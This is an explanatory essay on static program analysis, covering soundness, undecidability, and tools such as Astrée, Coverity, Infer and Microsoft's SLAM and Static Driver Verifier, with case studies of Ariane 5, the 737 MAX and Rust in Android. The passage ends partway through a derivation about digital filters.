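# Checking Large Codebases for One Kind of Error: Static Analysis from Astrée to Infer

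## What it means to check a program for one kind of error

Static analysis examines a program's source code, without running it, to establish how the program can behave. Source code is a sequence of instructions in a language such as C or Java. Most instructions read or change variables, which are named places for values, and those values usually depend on input that nobody knows in advance, such as what a user types or a sensor measures. A program of any real size therefore has far more possible runs than anyone could try. Programmers normally look for mistakes by testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results, but each test covers only one run. *Static Program Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from Aarhus University (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), gives a few lines of C that misuse memory in several ways, but only when somebody starts the program with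 exactly 42 arguments. A tester who never tries 42 arguments sees nothing wrong, and a standard compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, gives no warning.

Compilers have used static analysis since the early 1960s to produce faster code. Using it to find errors is more recent, and Møller and Schwartzbach observe that the most successful error-finding tools look for faults that make sense in most or all programs in a given language. Two examples are division by zero and reading past the end of an array (a numbered row of values). Both are runtime errors, operations that the language leaves undefined or that the programming rules forbid. Checking for one means checking a property, which is a precise statement about all runs of the program, such as that no division by zero ever happens. This can be done without knowing what the program is for.

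### Working with signs

Suppose a program computes 1/(2i+1), where i is a whole number that earlier instructions guarantee is at least 0, and we want to know whether it can ever divide by zero. Trying every value of i would never finish. An analysis of signs ignores the exact value and records only that i is zero or positive. Multiplying i by 2, which is positive, gives a result that is zero or positive, and adding 1, which is also positive, makes it positive. A positive number is not zero, so this single calculation shows that the division is safe for every i.

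The argument didn't use what the program is for, or even what 2i+1 stands for in it. It also doesn't rule out other errors. If the programmer should have written 2i+3, dividing by 2i+1 is still safe, but the answer is wrong.

The same method works for loops, which repeat instructions an unknown number of times. In *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot considers a loop that starts a variable x at 0 and keeps adding 1. Before the first round, x is zero. After one round it is positive, and adding 1 to a positive number gives a positive number, so further rounds produce no new sign. Therefore x is zero or positive at the start of every round, however many there are.

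Now suppose n is positive and the program divides by n−n+1. A positive number minus a positive number can have any sign (5−3, 3−5, 3−3), and the rules don't record that both numbers here are the same n. So the sign of n−n is unknown, and it is still unknown after adding 1. The analyzer can't rule out zero, so it raises an alarm, which is a report that the property may fail at this place. But n−n+1 equals 1 in every run, so this is a false alarm, or false positive, meaning a warning about an error that cannot happen.

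The opposite mistake is a missed bug, or false negative, which is a real violation that the analysis does not report. Careless rules for zero can cause one. Cousot gives the example of an analysis that classifies 0 as positive. Because a positive times a negative is negative, the analysis computes the sign of 0 times −1 as negative, although the product is 0. Such an analyzer would accept 1/(x·y) as safe when x is 0 and y is −1, and the program would divide by zero.

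An analysis is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it reports every possible violation of the property, and unsound if it may miss some. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that the word causes some confusion, because people who build automated testing tools call a tool sound when every error it reports is real, even if it misses others. Astrée's developers and Coverity's both use "sound" to mean that a tool misses no violations, though Astrée is sound in this sense and Coverity is not.

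The argument about 2i+1 relied on the assumption that i is a mathematical integer. A signed 32-bit variable can hold at most 2,147,483,647, and 2i+1 exceeds that limit when i = 1,073,741,824. On many machines the result wraps around to a negative number, which makes the claim "2i+1 is positive" false. The overflow is also a runtime error itself and needs a separate check.

### Why no tool can meet every demand

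The false alarm about n−n+1 is easy to fix. An analyzer could simplify n−n to 0 before it applies the rules, or it could track relations between quantities as well as their separate signs. But no number of such fixes would give a tool with no false alarms and no missed bugs for every program.

An example from Møller and Schwartzbach suggests that checking for even one kind of error can be hard. Their program reads three integers x, y and z and checks whether x³+y³+z³ equals 42. Whether any integers make this true was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when a search that took over a million hours of computing found some. Before then, a perfect checker for division by zero would have had to solve this problem itself to check a program that computes 1/(x³+y³+z³−42).

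It can also be proved that no checker is always right about division by zero. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If we take a program Q that contains no division and add a division by zero after its last instruction, the division happens if and only if Q stops. So a checker that was always right about division by zero could also decide whether any such Q stops, which is impossible. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. Møller and Schwartzbach make the same argument with a variable that holds 17 and changes to 18 only if some arbitrary computation finishes. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to, informally, every interesting question about what programs do with their inputs.

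Møller and Schwartzbach show that no checker can decide whether a program can fail, even if it only has to handle programs that always stop. Suppose such a checker, P, existed. We could then build a program M that takes the text of any program T and constructs another program, S. Given an input of length k, S simulates T running on its own text for at most k steps. S fails if T outputs "yes" within that time, and otherwise stops normally. Since S always stops, P can check it. M outputs "yes" if P finds that S cannot fail, and "no" otherwise. Now suppose M is given its own text, so that T is M. If M outputs "yes", then S never fails on an input of any length, which means that M never outputs "yes". If M outputs "no", then S fails on some input, which means that M does output "yes". Both cases are contradictions, so P cannot exist.

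(Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could go through all their states. The number of states makes this useless for programs of realistic size.)

The theorem rules out a single automatic tool that, for every program, terminates, misses no errors and raises no false alarms. It still allows a tool to be exactly right about a particular program, or about many of the programs people write. Each kind of tool gives up at least one of these requirements.

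Astrée looks for runtime errors in C programs. According to École Normale Supérieure's project page, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the designers responded to undecidability by building a tool that signals all possible errors, accepting that it would occasionally signal some that cannot happen. They also limited it to C programs without recursion (procedures that call themselves) or dynamic memory allocation (requests for new memory during a run), which still includes much of the software that controls aircraft. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) claimed only to prove certain properties of large programs in one family, "with few or no false alarms". Having no false alarms on one family does not contradict Rice's theorem, which is about all programs.

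Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, describe their product, Coverity, as deliberately unsound, meaning that it can miss errors. This let them start with the easiest cases and skip code that led to many false alarms or was too complex to analyse, even whole files. Infer, Facebook's analyzer, is built on a similar trade-off. Both tools still raise false alarms, but they raise fewer and can be used on more code.

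Verification tools can also relax the other requirements. Some are not fully automatic and need a person to write invariants, which are statements that hold every time execution reaches a given point. Others may run forever or run out of memory, according to the École Normale Supérieure page.

A tool that checks for division by zero could be sound by raising an alarm at every division, or avoid false alarms by never reporting anything. It is harder to build a useful tool between these extremes, because even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. According to the École Normale Supérieure page, one false alarm per hundred operations leaves 1,000 of them in a program with 100,000 operations, and somebody has to examine each one.

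People in the field disagree about how much the missing guarantee matters. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Astrée*, call unsound tools "bug hunters" and their own a "bug eradicator". They object that a bug hunter may stop reporting errors while many of the same class remain. Several of them work for the company that sells Astrée, but the objection is correct. Bessey and colleagues would be unlikely to dispute it, since they never offered a proof. They argue instead that a reasonable tool always finds bugs in a large system that nobody has checked before. Finding bugs without a guarantee that none remain is probably the better choice for most software, but it is much harder to accept for flight controls.

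Designers must also choose how far an analysis follows a program's behaviour between procedures, which are named pieces of code that other code can call. If one procedure computes a number and another divides by it, nobody can tell whether the division is safe from the second procedure alone. An analysis that follows behaviour across such calls is interprocedural. This matters for both sound and unsound tools, but it takes a lot of computation because a large program contains an enormous number of chains of calls.

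### From lint to Infer

The best-known early checker is lint, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in the late 1970s to find suspicious constructions in C programs that compilers accepted. Its descendants, called "linters", mostly flag style problems. In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation, which Astrée is based on. The theory turns reasoning like the sign rules into a general method with proofs of soundness.

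The accident that writers on the subject cite most readily is the first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official report, traced the failure to a single conversion in the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The software tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number, which depended on horizontal velocity, was too large. The unit's computer detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. The back-up unit, running identical software, had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic output from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine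 nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The software came from Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up five times more slowly, so the number stayed within its limit. On Ariane 5, the calculation served no purpose after lift-off.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error by examining every operation that could cause such a failure, and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 per cent, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. In static analysis terms, they dismissed an alarm as false. A sound analyzer would have raised the same alarm, but deciding correctly whether it was false would still have required somebody to supply the trajectory of Ariane 5, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's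 requirements. The Board also blamed the decision to shut the processor down, which it said "finally proved fatal". Among other things, it recommended reviewing all flight software to verify the range of values that any internal variable can take, which is very close to what Astrée computes.

It is hard to establish how much research the accident prompted. According to HackerNoon's *Crash and Burn*, a popular retelling, it increased support for work on the reliability of safety-critical systems, and the automated analysis of Ariane's Ada code was one of the first large-scale uses of static analysis. In the research literature, Kästner and colleagues use the accident as their standard example of what a runtime error can do, and Cousot and Cousot list it first among costly software failures when they introduce verification by abstract interpretation.

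Work on Astrée began from scratch at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris in November 2001. In November 2003 it produced its first proof for Airbus, showing that no runtime error could occur in the primary flight-control software of the A340, a program of 132,000 lines of C. The analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. Coverity turned a research bug-finder into a commercial product in 2002, when, as Bessey and colleagues recall, unsoundness was still controversial among researchers. By December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it. In 2013 Facebook bought Monoidics, a startup that had grown out of academic research on program analysis, and in 2015 it released the resulting analyzer, Infer, as open-source software.

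## Choosing a property and stating it precisely

Before running an analyzer, someone has to decide what it should look for. The absence of division by zero is a useful property because it means the same thing in every program, so one team can write the check once for all of them. "The program works" is not, because its meaning differs from program to program and usually nobody has written it down.

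Violations of the property also have to be visible in the code. A division by zero happens at a particular instruction with a particular value, and an analyzer can reason about both. Whether a menu confuses people depends on the people, so an analyzer can't determine it from the code alone. Finally, the error has to matter enough to justify the work of writing the check, examining the alarms and fixing the program.

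Properties that meet these conditions have come mostly from the programming language's definition, the rules for using other people's code, and past failures.

### Errors that the language defines

Blanchet and colleagues note that even "failure" is hard to define without a formal specification, which is a mathematical description of what a program should do. They therefore chose to have Astrée check for the absence of runtime errors, which all critical software requires. An analyzer can extract the conditions for this from the source code automatically, so engineers don't have to write a specification. For example, if the code divides a by b, b must not be zero, and if it reads item i of a ten-item array numbered from 0, i must be between 0 and 9. In *Proving the Absence of Run-Time Errors in Safety-Critical Avionics Code*, Cousot (2007) also includes misused pointers (variables that hold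 memory addresses) among the errors that Astrée targets.

The C standard does not fix the size of the ordinary number types, so whether 2i+1 overflows depends partly on the machine, and Astrée needs to know which machine the program will run on. The standard also permits some results that programmers rarely want. Under the standard, an unsigned integer (one that cannot be negative) that passes its upper limit wraps around and starts again from zero. An engineer adding up quantities of fuel would still call that an error. Astrée can raise an alarm for such cases, so its list of errors depends on what its users intend as well as on the standard. Engineers can also tell it what range each input may have, an assumption that matters a great deal when they clear alarms.

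### Rules for using an interface

Programmers often call procedures that somebody else wrote, through an interface that has rules of use. A compiler can check some of these rules, such as how many values a call must pass. It usually can't check rules about order, such as opening a file before reading it.

Microsoft had a strong reason to check rules of this kind in device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware such as a keyboard or a disk. Many companies write drivers, but most drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one mistake can crash the whole computer. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that driver bugs caused 85 per cent of crashes in Windows XP. Microsoft Research started the SLAM project in early 2000 to check that C programs use an external library's interface correctly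 (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004, *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*). Static Driver Verifier, or SDV, combined the SLAM engine with a set of rules for Windows drivers. Its developers said they did not aim to check whether a driver does anything useful, so a printer driver that printed every page blank could pass all the rules.

One rule requires a driver to acquire and release each spinlock in strict alternation. A lock stops two parts of a system from changing the same data at once. Code acquires the lock, changes the data and releases the lock. SDV's developers wrote the rule as a state machine with two states, unlocked and locked. Acquiring the lock moves the machine from unlocked to locked, and releasing it moves the machine back. Acquiring a lock that is already locked, or releasing one that is unlocked, is an error. The rule takes about twenty lines and contains nothing about the driver's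 purpose.

This is a safety property, which means that any violation shows up within a finite run. "The driver eventually answers every request" is not a safety property, because no matter how long we have waited, the answer might still come. SDV did not check properties of this kind.

To check the lock rule, SLAM adds the two-state machine to the driver's code, so that any run that breaks the rule reaches a specific error instruction. It then has to determine whether such a run is possible. A driver has far too many states to explore one by one, so SLAM builds a simplified program with the same branches, loops and calls, but only true-or-false variables. At first the only variable records whether the lock is locked.

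*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a 2011 retrospective by the tool's makers, gives the example of a driver that acquires a lock only if x > 0, copies some data, and then releases the lock only if x > 0. The first simplified version of the program has no information about x, so it allows both outcomes at each test. SLAM searches that version's runs and finds one that releases the lock without acquiring it, which breaks the rule.

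SLAM then checks whether the real driver could follow this path. The path requires x > 0 to be false at the first test and true at the second, but nothing changes x in between, so it is a false alarm. SLAM uses this contradiction to find the missing fact, and adds a variable to the simplified program that records whether x > 0. The two tests now always agree, and no run reaches the error. Because the simplified program allows every path that the real driver can take, this proves that the driver satisfies the rule. If the real driver could have followed the path, SLAM would have reported a bug and shown the steps that lead to it.

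Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It may go on forever, so SDV stops it after a time limit. In tests on 26 sample drivers, Ball and colleagues found that checks with a definite result took a median of two rounds. SLAM needed on average about eight true-or-false variables at each point in a program. They had guessed, correctly for these rules, that a narrow rule would depend on only a small part of a driver's state.

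Besides the engine, SDV needed a model of Windows, because Windows and its drivers call each other. SDV's developers wrote simplified versions of the Windows procedures by hand. For instance, a procedure that requests a resource can either succeed or fail in the model, and SDV explores both outcomes every time.

The rules were harder to write than the lock example suggests. The first sixty or so took more than three years. Each began as a suggestion in the documentation, and kernel experts often disagreed about the details. The developers showed the experts what SDV had reported and revised the rule if the report was false. A senior manager remarked that it took a PhD to write a rule. After the team drew up guidelines in 2007, summer interns could write rules, and all of them wrote rules that found real bugs. Of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version, verification experts had written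 only 60. The effort was worthwhile because thousands of drivers use the same interfaces, but it would be much harder to justify for rules that apply to a single program.

Writing rules down also improved a newer driver interface while Microsoft was still designing it. If the designers could not express a rule naturally, they tried to change the interface so that they could.

In 2006 Ball and colleagues published the results of running SDV on 126 drivers that had been in use for years. SDV reported 206 defects. The team had investigated 65 of them and found that 53 were real. One was in the driver for the parallel port, an old type of printer connection. The driver marked the same request as finished twice, which can corrupt memory that Windows has since reassigned. The bug had survived code reviews and extensive testing because it happened only if a user pulled a laptop out of its docking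 station while Windows was closing the port.

Microsoft later required its own Windows 7 drivers to pass SDV before release. In a retrospective, SDV's makers report that it ran after all the other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. They also report that about 90 per cent of its reports were correct for the older driver interface and 98 per cent for the newer one. They had no reliable data on drivers from other companies.

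SDV passed drivers on the assumption that they never write through an invalid pointer, which another analyzer would have to check, and that integers never overflow. It also examined only one thread of execution at a time. The engine had mistakes too. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) describes "false verification" in the first version, which could wrongly pass a driver because its simplified program left out some possible behaviour. On drivers for the older interface, the improved engine found 18 real defects that another engine, Yogi, missed, and it missed two that Yogi found. Stating a property precisely makes such mistakes easier to discover but doesn't prevent them.

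Microsoft has since retired SDV, and its driver kit for the 24H2 release of Windows no longer includes it. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* names a replacement, CodeQL, which lets programmers search code as if it were a database. Microsoft says it switched because CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project, new checks are easier to create, and a dedicated team at GitHub maintains it. But CodeQL cannot read SDV's rules, so somebody has to rewrite each one, and Microsoft conceded that CodeQL did not yet offer the same checks. The announcement does not compare how many bugs the two tools miss.

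### Rules from past failures

Sometimes an incident reveals a property that nobody had thought to write down. After a security issue in Windows drivers, Microsoft recommended that all drivers stop using certain older calls for requesting memory and switch to new ones that return memory filled with zeros. Memory that hasn't been zeroed may still contain data from other code. Microsoft then added an SDV rule that flags every use of the older calls.

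This rule is easy to state and check, but it only approximates the real concern, that a driver might use or reveal leftover data. A driver that overwrites the memory immediately is safe, but the rule flags it anyway. Such false alarms are probably acceptable when the fix is to replace one call with another. Facebook's security analyzer, Zoncolan, also gets rules from past incidents, while Coverity can infer some rules from the code itself.

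### When the program does what its designers intended

A program can satisfy all of these properties and still do great harm. In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down when it should not have. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high.

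The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that the failure of a single sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes. The sensor, which measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, wrongly indicated a high angle. Every 737 MAX has two such sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one, contrary to long-standing engineering principles and a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requirement. Indonesia's official investigation of the Lion Air crash included the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

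None of this requires a runtime error. The software received a false number that it could process normally, and it responded as Boeing had designed it to respond to a high angle. A proof that no runtime error can occur could have been entirely correct for MCAS, even for false readings, and the aircraft would still have crashed. (MCAS did not follow its specification in every respect. A heading in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* states that it failed to meet its own design requirements. But the reliance on one sensor was part of the design.)

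A check for runtime errors would at least have pointed to the faulty conversion on Ariane 5, but the 737 MAX needed a property such as "the failure of one sensor can never cause MCAS to push the nose down". That is fairly precise, and Astrée accepts additional requirements from its users, so a tool might have been able to check some version of it. But nobody could extract the property from the source code. Stating it takes an engineer who knows what the sensor measures, how it can fail and what the aircraft will do next. In this case people did know, since the FAA's requirement already ruled out the design. A better analyzer would not have helped unless somebody had insisted on that requirement.

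### Making the error impossible

If a kind of error is common and well understood, another option is to use a language that prevents it. The main example is memory safety. C and C++ let a program read or write beyond the end of an array, or use memory after releasing it, and attackers can exploit both mistakes to take control of a device. Rust, a newer language for the same kind of software, prevents most of these mistakes. Its compiler tracks which parts of a program may use each piece of memory and for how long, and rejects code that breaks the rules. If the compiler can't prove that an array access will stay in bounds, it adds a check that stops the program before an out-of-bounds access.

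The compiler's check is also a static analysis, and it raises false alarms when it rejects programs that would have run safely. Programmers then have to restructure the code or mark part of it "unsafe", which permits certain operations the compiler cannot verify.

Google has used Rust for a growing share of new code in Android. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In November 2025, Vander Stoep (2025) reported for Google in *Rust in Android* that such vulnerabilities had fallen below 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before public release. He therefore estimated a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and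 C++.

An estimate based on one bug is fragile, and Google is assessing its own decision. But if ten more such bugs turned up in the same code, the density would be 2.2 per million lines, still about 450 times lower than the figure for C and C++. It is harder to say how much of the overall decline is due to Rust, because Google also uses other protections, including a memory allocator that would have made the one Rust bug impossible to exploit.

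Vander Stoep lists static analysis among the expensive measures that he thinks never gave enough assurance for C and C++. This seems fair for software like Android, because most tools that can handle such code offer no guarantee, and Astrée originally excluded programs that allocate memory as they run, as most phone software does.

Analyzers are still needed. Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist, and about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, which is where the near miss occurred. More than 80 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities now have causes other than memory errors, and a driver written in Rust can still break many of an interface's rules. A memory-safe program can also stop running. A Rust program normally stops when it tries to read past the end of an array, which protects a phone from an attacker but may be little help in an aircraft. The unit on Ariane 5 also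 shut down after detecting its error. For flight controls, engineers need to know before take-off that the error will never occur, whatever language they use.

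## How Astrée proves that runtime errors cannot occur

Airbus wanted Astrée for flight-control programs that all have the same structure. Each program initializes its variables and then repeats one loop, which reads inputs, computes outputs, sends them to the hardware and waits for the next clock tick. Control engineers draw most of the program as block diagrams, and a tool turns the diagrams into C code. The loop takes up most of the 132,000 lines in the main program that Blanchet and colleagues analysed. Miné, in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, puts the number of loop iterations in a run at 3.6 million. The program has about 10,000 global variables, and nearly all of them depend on one another, so Astrée's designers couldn't check a small part of the program separately.

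A state of the program is the value of every variable at one moment. If we had the set of all states that can occur just before a division, we could check whether the divisor is zero in any of them. Nobody can compute such sets for a program of this size, so Astrée instead computes a description of each set that is simple enough to store and covers every state that can occur. False alarms arise because the description may also cover states that never occur. Abstract interpretation is the theory of how to compute such descriptions without missing any state that can occur.

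### Intervals, tests and joins

An abstract domain is a kind of description together with rules for updating it. The signs used earlier for 1/(2i+1) form one abstract domain. Astrée starts from another, which keeps one interval for each variable. If x is in [0, 3] and y is in [5, 6], then x+y is in [5, 9], because the smallest sum is 0+5 and the largest is 3+6. Similarly, x−y is in [−6, −2], because its extremes are 0−6 and 3−5.

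Every rule has to meet one condition. Write γ(D) for the set of states that a description D covers, S for an instruction, and S♯ for the analyzer's rule for that instruction. The condition is

S(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(S♯(D)).

In words, if we start from any state that D covers and run the instruction, the new description must cover the resulting state. If every rule meets this condition, the analyzer can apply the rules one after another through the whole program, and the final description will still cover every possible state. The careless rule that made 0 times −1 negative breaks the condition, which is why it led to a missed bug.

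When the analyzer reaches a test, it follows both branches. Suppose x is a whole number in [−10, 10], and the program sets y to −x if x is negative and to x otherwise. In the first branch, x must be in [−10, −1], so y is in [1, 10]. In the second, x and y are both in [0, 10]. Where the branches meet, the analyzer joins the ranges for each variable into the smallest range that covers both, which gives x in [−10, 10] and y in [0, 10].

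A join can add states that neither branch allows. Suppose one branch sets X to 0 and Y to 1, the other sets X to 1 and Y to 0, and the program then divides by X−Y. The divisor is always −1 or 1, but after the join the analyzer records only that X and Y are each in [0, 1]. It therefore computes a range of [−1, 1] for X−Y, which includes 0, and raises a false alarm. Astrée can postpone the join and analyse the division separately for each branch, which removes the alarm. Since each postponed join can double the work that follows, Astrée does this only in a few selected procedures.

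Joins can also become slow in large programs. The number of tests and the number of variables both grow with the program's length, so if every join went through every variable, a program twice as long would take four times the work. But two branches usually change only a few variables, so Blanchet and colleagues store the descriptions as trees that share their unchanged parts. A join then visits only the variables that differ.

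Astrée analyses the body of a procedure again at each call, using the values that hold there. This is the most precise way to handle procedure calls, but also the most laborious. It works because the programs contain no recursion, so the chain of calls always ends.

### Loops and widening

The analyzer has to cover all 3.6 million iterations of the main loop without going through them one at a time. It therefore looks for an invariant that holds at the start of every iteration.

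A small program sets x to 0 and then repeats x := 0.5x + 3, so x takes the values 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. To prove that x is always in an interval I, we need to show that I contains 0 and that a round which starts with x in I also ends with x in I. If F(I) is the smallest interval that contains 0 and every result of 0.5x + 3 for x in I, then both conditions hold exactly when F(I) ⊆ I. An interval with F(I) = I is called a fixpoint, and the smallest fixpoint, here [0, 6], is the tightest bound we can prove with intervals.

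The obvious way to find it is to start with [0, 0] and keep applying F. This gives [0, 3], [0, 4.5], [0, 5.25] and so on, but in exact arithmetic the sequence never reaches it. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) introduced methods that approximate the answer in finitely many steps when a sequence like this is infinite. Astrée uses widening, which jumps to a larger description to force the search to end.

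Astrée makes these jumps along a list of thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 1, 10, 100 and so on. The first application of F gives [0, 3]. Since the upper bound has grown, the analyzer raises it to the next threshold, which gives [0, 10]. One round takes 0 to 3 and 10 to 0.5·10 + 3 = 8. With the starting value 0 included, F([0, 10]) is [0, 8], which lies inside [0, 10]. This proves that the value stays within [0, 10] for any number of rounds.

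The analyzer can now tighten the result by applying F a few more times, which is called narrowing. It gets [0, 8], then [0, 7], then [0, 6.5]. Each of these intervals contains every value of x, because each value is either the starting value or the result of a round that began inside the previous interval, so the analyzer can stop after any step.

The thresholds matter because an early form of widening moved any growing bound straight to infinity. Narrowing couldn't have recovered a finite bound in this example, because half of infinity plus 3 is still infinity. Blanchet and colleagues show that for a loop x := αx + β with 0 ≤ α < 1, a bound M holds if it is at least as large as both the size of the starting value and |β|/(1−α). In the example, |β|/(1−α) is 3/0.5 = 6, and the first power of ten above that is 10. Nobody has to work out the 6 in advance, as long as the list of thresholds contains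 a number above it that isn't so large that the range itself sets off an alarm.

Widening may enlarge an interval more than necessary, which reduces precision. This doesn't make the analysis unsound, because the analyzer accepts an interval I only if F(I) ⊆ I. Miné wants the final, narrowed invariants to pass the same check, so that nobody has to trust the part of the analyzer that found them, which may have bugs.

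Astrée raises no alarms while it searches for a loop invariant. Once it finds one, it analyzes the loop again and reports every operation that could fail. After an alarm, it continues with only the values that do not cause the error. For example, if x is a non-negative integer and the program computes 1/x, Astrée reports a possible division by zero and then continues as if x were at least 1.

### Keeping track of relations between variables

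Intervals can express everything that Astrée has to prove, since "the divisor is never zero" and "the sum stays below the limit" are statements about the range of one quantity. But Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) point out in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* that intervals are not enough to express the proof. With intervals alone, the designers got far too many false alarms, usually because the safety of an operation depended on how two or more variables were related.

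A simple case is the counter that flight-control programs often use to check whether a signal has been on for the last n ticks. The code adds 1 to the counter R in each round while the signal is on and resets R to 0 when it goes off. With intervals alone, the analyzer raises its upper bound on R past one threshold after another until it reports a possible overflow. In reality, R can't exceed the number of clock ticks since the program started. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe in *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* the remedy they built into their first prototype. For each variable x, the analyzer also keeps intervals for x − clock and x + clock, where "clock" is an imaginary variable that counts ticks. While the signal is on, R and clock both go up by 1, so R − clock stays the same. When the signal goes off, R becomes 0, so R − clock is at most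 0. R − clock is therefore never above 0. Since a run has at most 3.6 million ticks, R is at most 3.6 million, far below the limit of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit integer.

This proof assumes a maximum running time, which the engineers supply. It says nothing about a computer that somebody leaves on for longer.

Another source of false alarms was arithmetic in which the same variable appears twice. Take X := X − 0.2X with X in [0, 1]. The interval rules put 0.2X in [0, 0.2] and then subtract, which gives [−0.2, 1] instead of the correct range, [0, 0.8]. As with n−n+1, the rules treat the two occurrences as unrelated. Astrée avoids this by linearization, rewriting an expression as a sum of variables with fixed coefficients before evaluating it. Here the expression becomes 0.8X, which gives the correct range. Astrée also does this across several instructions. The code generator sometimes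 produces Z := X followed by Y := X − Z, and Cousot and colleagues have the analyzer simplify the second instruction to Y := 0. According to *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, these simplifications are less robust than domains that record relations directly, but the computation they require grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem.

An analyzer has to record some relations between variables directly. In the earlier example, y is the absolute value of x, so if the program next tests whether y ≤ 5 and the test succeeds, x must be between −5 and 5. Intervals don't relate the two variables, so they narrow y to [0, 5] but leave x in [−10, 10]. Miné's octagon domain adds limits on sums and differences of two variables, in the form ±x ± y ≤ c. (With two variables, such limits enclose a shape with at most eight sides.) Both branches of the example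 satisfy y − x ≥ 0 and y + x ≥ 0, so the analyzer keeps both facts after the join. The first gives x ≤ y ≤ 5 and the second gives x ≥ −y ≥ −5.

Control programs contain less obvious versions of this. A rate limiter's output follows its input but can change only by a limited amount in each round. In an example from Cousot and colleagues, the input lies in [−128, 128] and the output changes by at most 16 per round. The output stays within [−128, 128] because it only moves towards the input. In interval analysis, however, the computed bound grows by 16 every round. The exact proof needs a relation between three variables, R = X − S, where X is the input and S is the previous output. Octagons can't express this relation, but they can express its consequence that R + S is at most 128. When the program raises the output, R is at least 0, so S is at most 128 and the new output is at most 128 + 16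 = 144. After widening to a threshold, Astrée reported a range of [−261, 261], which is about twice as wide as the true range but far too small to cause an overflow.

The time to process an octagon grows with the cube of the number of variables, so an octagon over 10,000 variables would take on the order of a trillion steps each time. Astrée therefore uses many small octagons. Before the analysis starts, it goes through each block of code and groups the variables that occur together in simple sums and comparisons into packs, each with its own octagon. One program needed 2,600 packs with an average of four variables. If every pack had exactly four, processing all of them would take about 170,000 steps. Astrée can miss a useful relation between variables in different packs, which may cause a false alarm but never a missed bug.

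Astrée needed a separate domain for Boolean variables, which are either true or false. Where a person might write "if X is not 0, compute 1/X", the generated code tends to store the result of the test in a Boolean variable B, do something else, and check B later. By then the intervals no longer record how B relates to X. Astrée therefore keeps a decision tree, with one set of intervals for when B is true and another for when B is false. If X is a whole number in [0, 10], then X is in [1, 10] in the true branch and is 0 in the false branch. The program divides only when B is true, so it never divides by 0.

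Such a tree doubles in size with each Boolean variable, and the program has about 4,000 of them. Blanchet and colleagues again used packs. An early method of choosing packs sometimes put 36 Booleans into one, which could mean nearly 70 billion cases and made the analysis very slow. The researchers found by experiment that a limit of three Booleans per pack, or eight cases, was enough.

All these domains run side by side and exchange results. When an octagon implies a tighter range for x than the interval does, the analyzer updates the interval, and the other domains can then use the new range.

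### The digital filter

Even with octagons and decision trees, Astrée could find no limits at all for some variables. The designers looked at the code that computed them and found digital filters. A filter smooths a stream of readings by computing each output from the new input and the previous outputs. In simplified form, each round computes

X' = aX − bY + t,

where X is the latest output, Y is the output before it, t depends on the input, and a and b are constants. X then becomes the new Y, and X' becomes the new X.

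Let a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, let t be anywhere in [−1, 1], and let X and Y start at 0. Even with the worst possible inputs, the output stays within about 9.3 of zero. But suppose the analyzer tries the interval [−M, M] for both X and Y. The largest value of aX − bY + t occurs when X = M, Y = −M and t = 1, and it is 1.5M + 0.7M + 1 = 2.2M + 1. This is always larger than M, so no interval passes the check. If M is 10, the next two bounds are 23 and 51.6, and the analyzer eventually reports an overflow.

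The problem is the corner where X = M and Y = −M. Y is the previous value of X, so this corner represents an output that swings from one extreme to the other in a single round, which the real filter can't do. An octagon cuts off some of the corners but still fails because, as Cousot and colleagues explain, each round rotates the shape and shrinks it only slightly, so some corner always sticks out of the old outline.

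An ellipse has no corners. Consider the quantity

Q = X² − aXY + bY².

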